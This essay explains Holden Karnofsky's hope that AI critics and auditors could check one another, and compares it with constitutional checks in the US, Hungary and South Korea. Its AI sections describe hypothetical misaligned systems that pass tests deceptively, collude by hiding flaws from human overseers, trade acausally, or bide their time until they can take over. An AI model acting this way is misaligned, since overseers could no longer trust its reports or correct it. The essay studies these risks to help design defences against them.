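# Checks and balances among AI systems: Holden Karnofsky's hope and the constitutional analogy

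## What Karnofsky proposed and how political the analogy is

"AI checks and balances" is Holden Karnofsky's name for using varied AI systems to critique, audit and supervise each other on behalf of humans. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described the idea to general readers in December 2022 in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. It was one of three ways he thought people might keep AI systems from overpowering humanity.

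The term "checks and balances" comes from constitutional government. Separation of powers divides the making, executing and judging of law among different offices. Checks and balances let one office block, review or remove another, so that citizens need not rely on the good character of any one officeholder. Applied to AI, the phrase suggests that a group of systems could be safe as a whole even if no member is safe alone. Whether that is plausible depends on what Karnofsky proposed, which is less political than the name.

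Karnofsky starts from the difficulty of testing AI systems. Developers build modern systems largely by trial and error, in which a system attempts a task, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts. Nobody writes its aims into the code, so it may come to pursue aims its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Tests may miss this because a capable system might behave well only while it is being tested. Karnofsky compares the developers to cycling's drug testers, to whom Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean because he was unusually good at concealment. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak evidence of how a system would behave in power. Karnofsky compares this problem to King Lear's, who decides how much of the kingdom to give each daughter before he has seen any of them rule.

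The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra combined these worries in an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make a parent's decisions, such as where to live and which school to attend. The child gets no résumés or references and must choose using whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can think up. All the applicants have reason to interview well, but some are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who will please the child now even if it harms the child later, and some are "schemers" who want the money.

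Karnofsky's other two hopes would each give the child a new advantage. One is "digital neuroscience", the decoding of an AI system's internal workings, which corresponds to the child being able to read minds. The other is "limited AI", which corresponds to the child hiring someone with narrow authority or knowledge. With checks and balances, the child is as ignorant as before, but the candidates evaluate and criticise one another, so the child only has to verify some basic facts to learn who is best.

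### Critics, auditors and flaw-finders

Computer security is the simplest case. If AI systems might exploit weaknesses in software to gain money or power, developers could train other AI systems to find, expose and patch those weaknesses. The most worrying weaknesses are probably the ones that AI systems notice far more easily than humans do, and other AI systems are well placed to find them.

Karnofsky extends the pattern from software to behaviour. A critic is an AI system that developers train or tell to find faults in another system's plans, answers or behaviour. One critic could read a proposed plan and explain how it might have unintended results. Another could examine a suspect system's internal workings and write up any evidence of dangerous aims in terms that humans can follow. Auditors would pick pieces of behaviour at random and examine them closely. Karnofsky (2022) had already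 suggested one way to do this in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, a longer and more technical essay from that August. A company would take some AI-written code that its normal process had passed as safe and spend a hundred times the usual effort examining it again.

The scheme depends on rewarding the auditor and the audited system differently. The audited system earns reward for answers that humans rate highly, so it may learn to produce answers that only look right. The auditor earns reward for a compelling argument that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky had worried earlier that repeated human audits could backfire by teaching a system to fool human auditors. An AI auditor would be harder to fool, he suggests, because the system would have to fool something like a copy of itself. For the same reason, the auditor needs only whatever unusual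 abilities the audited system has to do better than a human auditor.

Karnofsky's most careful piece of design is in a footnote about why a misaligned flaw-finder would report flaws instead of hoarding them. A weakness is often easy to recognise but hard to exploit straight away, so a system with its own aims might keep quiet until it had collected enough weaknesses and had a good opportunity to use them. But if developers train a system only to find and patch flaws, reporting one becomes about the most rewarding thing it can do, and reporting none earns a terrible score. They could also run several such systems and give each even a moderate score only if it finds flaws the others missed. A system that stays silent then loses reward immediately and benefits later only if all the others stay silent too, which it can't count on if the systems differ enough that none can confidently predict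 the rest.

Karnofsky gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose six finders notice the same flaw, and each reports it with probability $p$. If they decide independently, the flaw stays secret with probability $(1-p)^6$, which is about 12% when $p$ is 0.3. If the six are near-copies that all decide alike, the flaw stays secret 70% of the time, the same as with a single finder. The other five therefore help only to the extent that they decide independently, and much of the argument over AI checks and balances is about how independent AI systems would be.

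### Adjudication, collusion and late failure

The August essay is set in a fictional company, "Magma", which expects that it could build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means AI that could automate and greatly speed up scientific and technological progress. Magma has six months to two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky puts checks and balances near the centre of those precautions, then discusses three pitfalls.

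One difficulty is adjudication. If one AI system accuses another of deception, either could be lying, and until Magma has a system it can fully trust, the final judge has to be a human, perhaps with AI help. Some accusations are easy to check. A critic that claims to have found an input that makes another system misbehave can hand over the input, and anyone can try it. Other disputes allow no such test, and the arguments may persuade by playing on human biases, whether or not they are true, or may be too hard for the judge to understand. In the heir analogy, adult A says that adult B is lying, B denies it, and the eight-year-old has to decide whom to believe. Karnofsky calls the outcome uncertain in the Cold Takes essay. He does see one benefit if adjudication fails, since a company with many AI disputes it cannot settle has good evidence that misalignment is a serious problem. The benefit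 is small, because that evidence would not show the company which system to switch off.

Karnofsky gives the most space to collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to hide something from the humans they are meant to inform. In his story, an AI system proposes a plan that would end with humans losing control, and Magma gives the plan to a panel of critics. One critic sees the danger but keeps quiet, because it also sees that the AI systems that end up in control could benefit it in return, perhaps by reconstructing it later and assigning it reward. Weaker critics may not notice this incentive, but they may well miss the danger too. The main obstacle to the plan is a critic that sees the danger and does not want the reward, either because it cares only about the short run or because it is robustly aligned. Even then, the system that proposed the plan might deceive that critic, or confuse the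 argument until no human can tell whether the criticism is valid.

Such a deal need not involve communication. If powerful AI systems all end up wanting something like a high total of reward for AI systems in general, a takeover would automatically benefit them all, and a critic might sacrifice itself for that outcome as people die for their country. Systems with different goals could still bargain covertly, and could trust each other's promises if they can inspect each other's internal states. Karnofsky also mentions acausal trade, in which parties cooperate without contact because each reasons about how the other would act. For instance, a system might suspect that it is in a simulation where other AI systems are testing its willingness to cooperate. He leaves open how likely advanced AI systems are to do this. Deals could also stretch across time, with a system feigning safe motives during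 a test in the hope that some later system will reward it.

Much depends on whether AI systems form indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them, such as "I should control many paperclips" rather than "The world should contain many paperclips." Suppose a system expects its developers to replace it soon whatever it does. If its goal is non-indexical, it can accept shutdown and keep a successor's secret, because the successor will make the paperclips. If its goal is indexical, it gains nothing from the successor's success and does better to collect today's reward, including any reward for revealing the secret. On this account, selfish AI systems would be safer to set against each other than devoted ones, which is close to how James Madison hoped to use ambition in American government. The protection is only partial, because a promise to reconstruct a selfish system would still tempt it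 to keep the secret.

Both problems may also appear late. Checks that work on less capable systems could stop working once AI systems see and do many things that humans cannot. The checks would fail if the systems coordinated and corrupted their own training during even a single phase. A good record so far would then be weak evidence about the next generation.

Karnofsky's counter-measure is variety:

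- **Incentives.** One critic looks for the best available argument that another system is deceptive, while another simply answers whether it is. Some lose heavily for a false alarm, others for missing a flaw that turns up by another route.
- **Capability.** Some critics are larger or run on more computing power. Some have deliberate limits, such as an inability to plan far ahead.
- **Information.** Some can see another system's internal state and others cannot, and developers can leave random facts out of what a given critic knows.

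Magma could also train the same model several times from different random starting points, hoping for unplanned differences between the resulting models. A scheming AI would then have to deceive or bribe many models whose behavior it couldn't predict.

Karnofsky acknowledges that more varied critics will disagree more, and that a human has to settle the disagreements. He suggests that one warning from a critic that seldom raises false alarms may be enough to act on, while warnings from critics that often raise them should be considered in aggregate. The arrangement doesn't have to be perfect, since even a small rise in the odds of getting caught can make deception much less worthwhile. He adds that colluding critics would probably still report some real flaws while hiding the most important ones. That benefit seems smaller than he makes it sound, because finding the important flaws is the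 reason for having critics.

He does not predict that any of this will succeed. If AI systems suddenly become far more powerful than their supervisors, he expects none of Magma's measures to save the situation. In the case where they don't, he considers the effectiveness of "AI checks and balances" one of the key remaining questions. The answer depends largely on how likely advanced collusion is, and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler disagree about that. In both essays he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

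### How much government is in it

Karnofsky's proposal has very little political content. In the Cold Takes essay, he borrows the phrase "checks and balances" but never develops a comparison with government. The analogy he does develop is about a child and job candidates, and he uses it to address deception rather than a balance among rivals for power.

The difference matters when drawing lessons from constitutions. A president's veto restrains a legislature by stopping a bill, whether or not it reveals anything. An AI critic mostly reports what it finds and leaves humans to decide what to do, so the nearest public office is probably the state auditor. (Karnofsky does mention AI systems that might "even rewrite" others, which would be a real power, but he doesn't elaborate.) Humans also act as judge and employer of all the AI systems, whereas nobody outside a constitution has that role unless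 one counts the voters. Constitutional checks are also supposed to be permanent, but Karnofsky hopes that AI systems will use the time the balance provides to help build successors that pose no threat even without it.

So political history cannot confirm or refute the proposal outright, but it can provide some evidence about parts of the proposal, such as how watchers stay independent of the people they watch and who acts when a warning comes.

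### The law-abiding majority

Karnofsky made a more political claim in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he worked at the AI company Anthropic, in which his family has a large financial stake through his wife, the company's president and co-founder. Wiblin suggested that a few careful companies might make no difference, because the worst of the leading AI systems could decide the outcome for everyone.

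Karnofsky replied that this would require a small minority to defeat a majority with most of the resources, and that history offers few examples. Police work under constraints that criminals ignore, and there is still "pretty good rule of law". He imagined three leading companies that have the best models and the most customers and take moderate precautions. A second group takes fewer precautions and lags behind them, and some irresponsible parties take none. The leading companies' AI systems run most of the economy and try to preserve the rule of law, detect rogue systems and sabotage whatever those systems do outside the law. He expects the good side to win if it has 99%, 90% or 70% of the resources, though he stresses that nothing guarantees this.

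The argument is reasonable as a starting presumption, but it depends on several conditions. The careful companies have to be ahead, and Karnofsky says there is a problem if they are not. Wiblin raised engineered pandemics, a company that leaps far beyond its competitors, and armies that hand weapons over to AI too early for fear of falling behind. Karnofsky granted that recklessness can sometimes be an advantage. He did not discuss coups, which are a harder case for his reading of history because a small group in the right offices can defeat a much larger and richer population, at least for a time, without starting with most of the resources.

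However, Karnofsky expects that humans would be in deep trouble if nearly every AI system sought control of the world, even if the systems had different motives, and especially if their abilities far exceeded human ones. This suggests that rivalry among AI systems would not be enough to keep the public safe. He thinks AI systems at different companies might struggle to coordinate, but also that a patient system's best strategy could be to stay helpful and honest until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. Until then, it would have done nothing wrong for an audit of its behaviour to find.

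Mutual supervision and a law-abiding majority are therefore separate claims. Mutual supervision is a way for humans to get information, and it can start from AI systems that nobody trusts. It fails if the systems collude or if the human judge cannot follow the dispute. The law-abiding majority claim concerns resources and force, and assumes that most AI systems already behave decently. It fails if attackers have a large enough advantage or if the majority is less law-abiding than it seems. This claim depends partly on supervision, because humans need some way to learn which AI systems are law-abiding before handing over the economy.

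Karnofsky's proposal also relies on the companies, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was "less positive" than before about using unusual governance structures to keep them careful. One such structure is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Wiblin expected to gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. Karnofsky had liked these structures partly because they are hard to undo, but he now gives more weight to the ways they can go wrong and provoke a backlash. He describes the trust as an experiment that guarantees nothing.

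On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names Karnofsky as the person who led its development. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone to put safeguards in place, less responsible developers could take the lead. This matches the interview's premise that careful developers must also be strong. GovAI reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself decided when the check on it applied, and it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher level of AI capability, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

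## The United States: rival offices and the parties that join them

A company that decides when its own safeguards apply is the judge in its own case. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* that nobody should be, because self-interest biases judgment. Madison, Hamilton and Jay published these essays in 1787 and 1788 to persuade Americans to adopt the Constitution, which Madison had done much to design. His remedy was to give people in other offices both the power to object and a selfish reason to use it.

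Madison was building on Montesquieu, a French judge whose *The Spirit of the Laws* came out in 1748. In book 11, he argues that anyone with power tends to abuse it, so a constitution must enable one power to stop another. He wanted powers separated because combining them invites oppression. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical ones and execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over people's lives, and a judge who also executes them can behave like an oppressor. Montesquieu's model was England, where the king could veto a law but could not make one alone.

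Opponents of the American Constitution complained that it broke Montesquieu's rule because its departments shared some powers. Madison replied in Federalist 47 that Montesquieu objected only to the same hands holding the whole power of two departments. He pointed out that the English king both appointed judges and vetoed laws, and that no American state had kept its departments fully apart. In Federalist 48 he argued that the departments would not stay separate unless each had some control over the others.

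### Means and motives

Madison did not believe that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", were enough to restrain each office. Virginia's constitution declared its three departments separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature often decided matters that belonged to the courts and was getting used to directing the executive. The other departments could not effectively resist because they depended on the legislature for their pay.

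Pennsylvania had tried an audit by a Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to find out whether anyone had violated the state constitution. It found that the legislature had done so flagrantly. This council is probably the closest thing in *The Federalist* to Karnofsky's AI auditors, and Madison considered it a failure. Some of its leading members had held office during the years they were reviewing. It split into two parties that opposed each other on every question, even unrelated ones. Although the council had correctly identified the abuses, Madison knew of no case in which its findings had changed what officials did, and in one dispute the legislature seems to have rejected the council's interpretation and won.

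So Federalist 51 asks for more than information. Each office needs the means to resist the others:

- The president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto.
- The Senate can refuse the president's nominees for judgeships and senior posts.
- The House can impeach officials, including the president, and the Senate can then remove them by a two-thirds vote.
- Courts can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution. Hamilton defended this power, now called judicial review, in Federalist 78.

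The people in each office also need a motive to defend its powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, and he wanted to tie an officeholder's personal interest to the powers of the office. A senator becomes less important if the Senate loses its powers, so even a selfish senator should defend them. For the same reason, the members of one office should have little say over who fills the others or what they earn. Judges are an exception because the president and Senate choose them, but Madison expected permanent tenure to end any dependence they felt on whoever appointed them.

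Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and the rival offices "auxiliary precautions". All the offices ultimately draw their authority from the people, who can refuse to re-elect officials who abuse it. But Madison doubted that voters could fairly judge every dispute between offices. In Federalist 49 he predicted that they would usually side with the legislators, whom they knew best, and that party feeling would decide the outcome whatever the merits.

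Karnofsky also relies on self-interest when he proposes rewarding AI auditors for exposing other systems. Madison, however, expected the motive to come with the office. Nobody had to teach senators to want influence, and long experience of politics had given people a fair idea of how ambitious men behave. An AI developer has to train the motive into the auditor and cannot easily confirm that the training worked, because an auditor that reports every flaw the developer plants may only be trying to pass a test.

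### When one party holds every office

In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (Harvard Law Review, 2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that Madison was wrong about what motivates even human officials. Elected officials want to keep their jobs and get the policies they favour. Voters seldom reward members of Congress for defending its powers, and a member who shares the president's party and aims may gain more from the president's success than from resisting him. The president and Congress therefore compete when different parties control them and tend to cooperate when one party controls both. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes also argue that the courts are independent only under divided government.

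Madison had seen part of the problem. He noticed the parties on Pennsylvania's council, and he warned in Federalist 49 that two departments might combine against the third. But he expected a large republic to contain so many interests that an oppressive majority would rarely form. Within about a decade, national parties began joining those interests together.

The famous cases fit the objection. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Congress investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair while Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. The president's opponents also controlled the House for all four presidential impeachments, including Donald Trump's two.

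But famous cases are a biased sample, and the political scientist David Mayhew found in 1991 that divided government did not lead to more high-profile investigations. David Parker and Matthew Dull later looked beyond high-profile cases, collecting 1,015 hearings from 1947 to 2004 in which congressional committees investigated alleged wrongdoing by the executive branch. They found that divided government brought more and longer investigations, but LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) notes that this held only in the House. Parker and Dull's *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013) found that the most partisan House committees responded most strongly to divided control. Committees also investigate under unified government, but MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that they often revisit the policies of an earlier president from the other party.

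The number of hearings reveals little about their quality. Brookings (2016) examined the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012 and concluded that other factors predicted quality and impact better than divided government did. In *Divided government matters*, Parker (2010) also warned that more investigation does not necessarily mean better government. Partisan committees investigate a rival president, but not the deals that help members of both parties get re-elected. An AI auditor rewarded for making a damaging case could similarly miss some problems, including any fault it shares with the system it audits.

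Still, an investigation can restrain a president without leading to a law or removal from office. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 hearings from 1953 to 2006 that contained specific allegations of executive misconduct, and compared the days of hearings each month with the president's approval rating. Because unpopular presidents attract more investigations, they used the number of days Congress was in session to isolate the effect of the hearings. They found that more hearings lowered approval, while routine oversight without an allegation of misconduct had no detectable effect. In a separate survey experiment, the same charge did more damage when it came from a congressional committee. These investigations worked through Madison's primary control by giving the public a reason to withdraw its support.

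Voters can also end unified government. After Democrats won the House in 2018, its committees held 261 hearings on the executive branch in 2019 and 144 in the pandemic year of 2020, when they sent more letters instead. Reynolds and Gode counted these hearings in *Divided Government, Disruptive President* (2021) but did not collect matching figures for 2017 and 2018, so their counts cannot be used to measure how much the election changed oversight.

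Other restraints operate between elections. States have their own governments and can sue the federal one. Members of a president's party sometimes break with him, as seven Republican senators did when they voted to convict Trump in 2021, though the vote fell ten short of the number needed. Rapallo (2026) argues that even a minority party in Congress has a range of investigative powers under chamber rules and federal law, and need not choose between total obstruction and passivity. Federal judges have permanent tenure, though a party with a large enough majority may be able to remake the courts, as Hungary's governing party did after 2010.

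### Tariffs and removals

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024, which made the next two years a hard test of these restraints. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then claimed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, allowed him to respond with tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

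Congress could have voted to end the emergencies. On 2 April 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the one used to justify the Canadian tariffs, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. But the House majority had already adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward the deadline for voting on such a resolution, so the deadline never arrived. The House did not vote against the Canadian tariffs until February 2026, and the president could have vetoed the resolution anyway. This is close to what Levinson and Pildes would predict, since most of the ruling party had no motive to use the means Congress had to defend its power over taxation.

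The Supreme Court did restrain the president when it ruled 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president regulate imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The majority included three justices appointed by Republican presidents, two of them by Trump, according to TechNews's *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*. That is good evidence against the claim that courts are independent only under divided government. However, the check was slow, because importers had already been paying the tariffs for about a year. It was also narrow, because the Court interpreted one law and did not rule out tariffs under others.

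The Court sided with the president on his power to fire the leaders of independent agencies. Congress had set up dozens of these agencies and let the president dismiss their leaders only for a cause such as neglect of duty. One was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other. Trump fired both Democratic members in March 2025, as the BBC reported in *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, 6–3, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

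According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove any agency leaders who exercise it. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice. The same day, the Court upheld similar protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters asked why only the agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt.

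Whether the Slaughter decision weakened checks and balances depends partly on which check matters more. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so a defender of the ruling can appeal to what Madison called the primary control on government, its dependence on the people. But if the rivalry between offices comes mainly from party, a commission with seats for both parties keeps some rivalry inside the executive branch even when one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress. Congress had chosen that arrangement, and it will struggle to bargain for a replacement. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, noted that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from the agencies, since a president would probably veto any such law.

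### People outside the design

Madison's checks depend on the ambitions of officeholders, who have most reason to protect the people who can reward or remove them. Enslaved people, almost 18% of the population in the 1790 census, could do neither. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allotting House seats, which increased the political power of the states that enslaved them. It also barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808. In *Federalist No. 42*, Madison wished the ban could have come at once, but presented even the delayed power to impose it as a gain for humanity.

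For decades the offices did restrain each other on matters other than slavery. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832, and the Senate censured him in 1834 for his campaign against the bank. But in 1850 both houses passed, and the president signed, a law that forced officials in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the Supreme Court did overrule Congress on slavery, as the system was designed to allow, but its ruling that Congress could not ban slavery from the federal territories left enslaved people worse off.

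Abraham Lincoln had described the underlying problem three years earlier, in a speech that Sunstein (2025) quotes in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*. Lincoln said that when a white man governs himself, that is self-government, but when he also governs another man, that is despotism. By 1860 the country held almost four million people in slavery, and it took a civil war to free them.

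## Hungary and South Korea: checks that were captured and checks that held

In the United States, a party cannot rewrite the Constitution just by winning every national election, because three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment. In Hungary in 2010, a two-thirds majority in the single-chamber parliament was enough to change the constitution. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won that majority in April. They took 53% of the party-list vote, but the electoral system favoured the largest party and gave them 263 of 386 seats, or 68%.

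Most of what followed was legal at the time, partly because Fidesz could change the rules first. One article required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, and Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal it. Parliament adopted the new constitution in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, with the Socialists and the greens boycotting.

The main obstacle was the Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated its judges, so a government needed some opposition support. Fidesz gave the parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats, which let it choose judges alone. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Parliament passed a revised version and removed most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In 2011 it enlarged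 the court from 11 judges to 15, and by spring 2013 Fidesz had chosen a majority of them. A constitutional amendment in March 2013 stopped the court from reviewing the content of amendments, so the government could keep a law the court had rejected by writing it into the constitution.

Fidesz also chose the people who ran the other oversight bodies:

- **Audit.** László Domokos, a Fidesz member of parliament, became head of the State Audit Office in 2010 for twelve years. In December 2017, four months before an election, the office fined Jobbik, a leading opposition party, more than 300 million forints over cheap billboard space.
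- **Prosecution.** Péter Polt, a former Fidesz candidate, became chief prosecutor for nine years.
- **Judicial appointments.** A new office with wide powers over judges' careers went to Tünde Handó, whose husband was a Fidesz politician and had helped write the constitution.
- **Media.** Parliament elected all five members of a new Media Council for nine years, and Fidesz had nominated every one.

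Long terms are a standard way to protect officials from political pressure, but in Hungary they mostly protected Fidesz's appointees from the next government. The offices kept their names and most kept their formal powers, but few of the officials wanted to use those powers against Fidesz's government.

### Elections as the remaining check

Elections were harder to capture, though Fidesz tilted them in its favor. It cut parliament to 199 seats and redrew the districts, and in 2014 it won 67% of the seats with 45% of the list vote. International observers found in 2018 and 2022 that voters had a real choice but that the governing party benefited from state resources and biased media.

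Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 despite sixteen years of captured oversight, and Orbán left office. Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Voters could still remove Orbán, but only after the opposition had lost three elections. The size of the victory mattered a great deal because, with a bare majority, Magyar would have governed under a constitution that only two-thirds of parliament could change and alongside officials whom Fidesz had chosen.

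Magyar's government has used its two-thirds majority quickly. In June it introduced a retroactive eight-year limit on serving as prime minister, which bars Orbán from returning to the office, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) from the Warsaw think tank OSW. A second amendment targeted President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. The court's president at the time, Péter Polt, was 70. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares the age limit to one that Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges, which the EU's highest court found unlawful. The public had five days to comment on the amendment. Parliament passed it on 13 July, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

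Human Rights Watch accepts that the new government has a mandate to undo Fidesz's stacking of institutions, but objects to the haste and the lack of due process. The government did face an awkward choice. It could have tried to impeach Sulyok, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the case. When a party has captured the court, repairing the system by the ordinary procedure requires the court's approval, and bypassing the procedure repeats what the party did. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) describes a better sign, Tisza's plan to make a constitutional majority harder to win, which would restrain Tisza as well.

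### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attacked the checks on him openly and in a single night. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. They had rejected his budget and moved to impeach a long list of his officials, and he had vetoed their bills. The events of 3 and 4 December 2024 took about six hours:

| Time | Hours after the declaration | Event |
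|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | 0 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 23:00 | ½ | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About midnight | 1½ | Special forces land at the Assembly, where police are blocking the gates |
| 01:02 | 2½ | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 04:30 | 6 | Yoon and his cabinet lift it |

The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it, so 151 members had to get into the building. Some climbed the walls. Thousands of citizens gathered outside and stood in front of military vehicles, while parliamentary staff barricaded the doors with furniture.

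Some officers also held back. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out. He did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river to the Assembly. Colonel Kim Moon-sang testified that he delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him why they were flying. Officers who face prosecution have good reason to stress their reluctance, and Yoon denied giving the order. But the Constitutional Court accepted the main point, and credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police doing their duty passively.

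Removing Yoon was harder than stopping him, because impeachment took 200 votes. On 7 December nearly all of his People Power Party boycotted the vote and the motion failed. A week later it passed with 204 votes, at least twelve from his party. The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine judges, and removal requires six votes, so a single dissent would have returned Yoon to office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, declined to fill the empty seats until the parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two more judges.

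On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. Hong explains their reasoning in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Yoon had argued that he declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition's abuses. The court answered that there is no "warning" form of martial law, and that a president's sense of crisis is not enough without an actual crisis that the police cannot handle. It also criticised the opposition for obstructing Yoon and refusing to compromise. Two of the eight judges were due to retire two weeks later, which would have brought the court back to six.

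The criminal cases against Yoon are still going on. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, the only other sentence the law allows (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The court will rule on 26 January 2027 (Yoon Min-sik, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, Korea Herald, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, for offences that included bypassing the cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest, became final in July 2026 when the Supreme Court upheld it (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

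### Why people resisted together

In "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (American Political Science Review, 1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast offered a general explanation of when citizens stop a ruler. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. If the ruler violates citizens' rights, each group decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. Resisting hurts those who take part, and it succeeds only if both groups join in.

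Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose each group has 8 when the ruler respects its rights, loses 4 if the ruler violates them, and pays 1 to resist. If the ruler wrongs both groups and a group gives in, it keeps 4. If it resists alone, it keeps 3. If both resist, the ruler falls and each keeps 7. Both outcomes are stable, because no group wants to resist alone and no group wants to drop out of a resistance that would succeed. What matters is what each expects of the other. If a group thinks the other will resist with probability $q$, it should resist when

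$$7q + 3(1-q) > 4,$$

which means when $q$ is above 1/4.

A shrewder ruler wrongs only one group, A, and leaves B alone. B then has 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it resists, whether or not the ruler falls, so in a single encounter B stays out and the ruler wins. B has a reason to help only if it may need A's help later. Suppose that if B refuses, nobody ever resists again and the ruler takes 4 from B in every later period, whereas if B helps, the ruler's fall deters all later violations. If B values each period at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before it, helping is worthwhile when

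$$7 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 8 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means when $\delta$ is at least 1/5. So B does not need to be very far-sighted. But if B is confident that the ruler will always favour it, the future loss disappears, and so does its reason to help.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation, or each will doubt that the other will act. Weingast argues that a constitution can solve this by setting a limit that both recognise in advance.

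The line Yoon crossed in South Korea was unusually clear because there was no war, the country remembered military rule, and soldiers were breaking into parliament on live television. Yoon seems to have understood that a less clear line would help him. In December 2026, an appeal court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create the conditions for martial law, and sentenced him to 23 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If North Korea had retaliated, many more Koreans might have thought martial law was justified. Hungary had no comparably clear violation. Changing how a committee nominates judges does not bring people out to protest, and Fidesz's voters, who correspond to B, had little reason to expect to be the next victims.

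The model fits both countries, but it would also have fit other outcomes, because the same payoffs can lead to resistance or surrender. Party control may also explain much of the difference. Yoon's opponents already held the Assembly, and 172 of the 190 votes against martial law came from outside his party. Orbán's opponents had less than a third of parliament, and a South Korean president with a majority like his might not have needed soldiers.

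Two hand-picked countries are also a poor guide to how often checks hold. "How Democracies Prevail" (Vanessa Boese and colleagues, Democratization, 2021) covers democracies across the world since 1900 and distinguishes avoiding a substantial decline in democracy from avoiding breakdown once a decline has begun. Most democracies were good at avoiding decline, but only about one in five of those that began to decline avoided breakdown. The researchers counted 59 episodes of decline and 36 democratic breakdowns after 1993. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with resilience at both stages, while wealth was associated only with avoiding decline.

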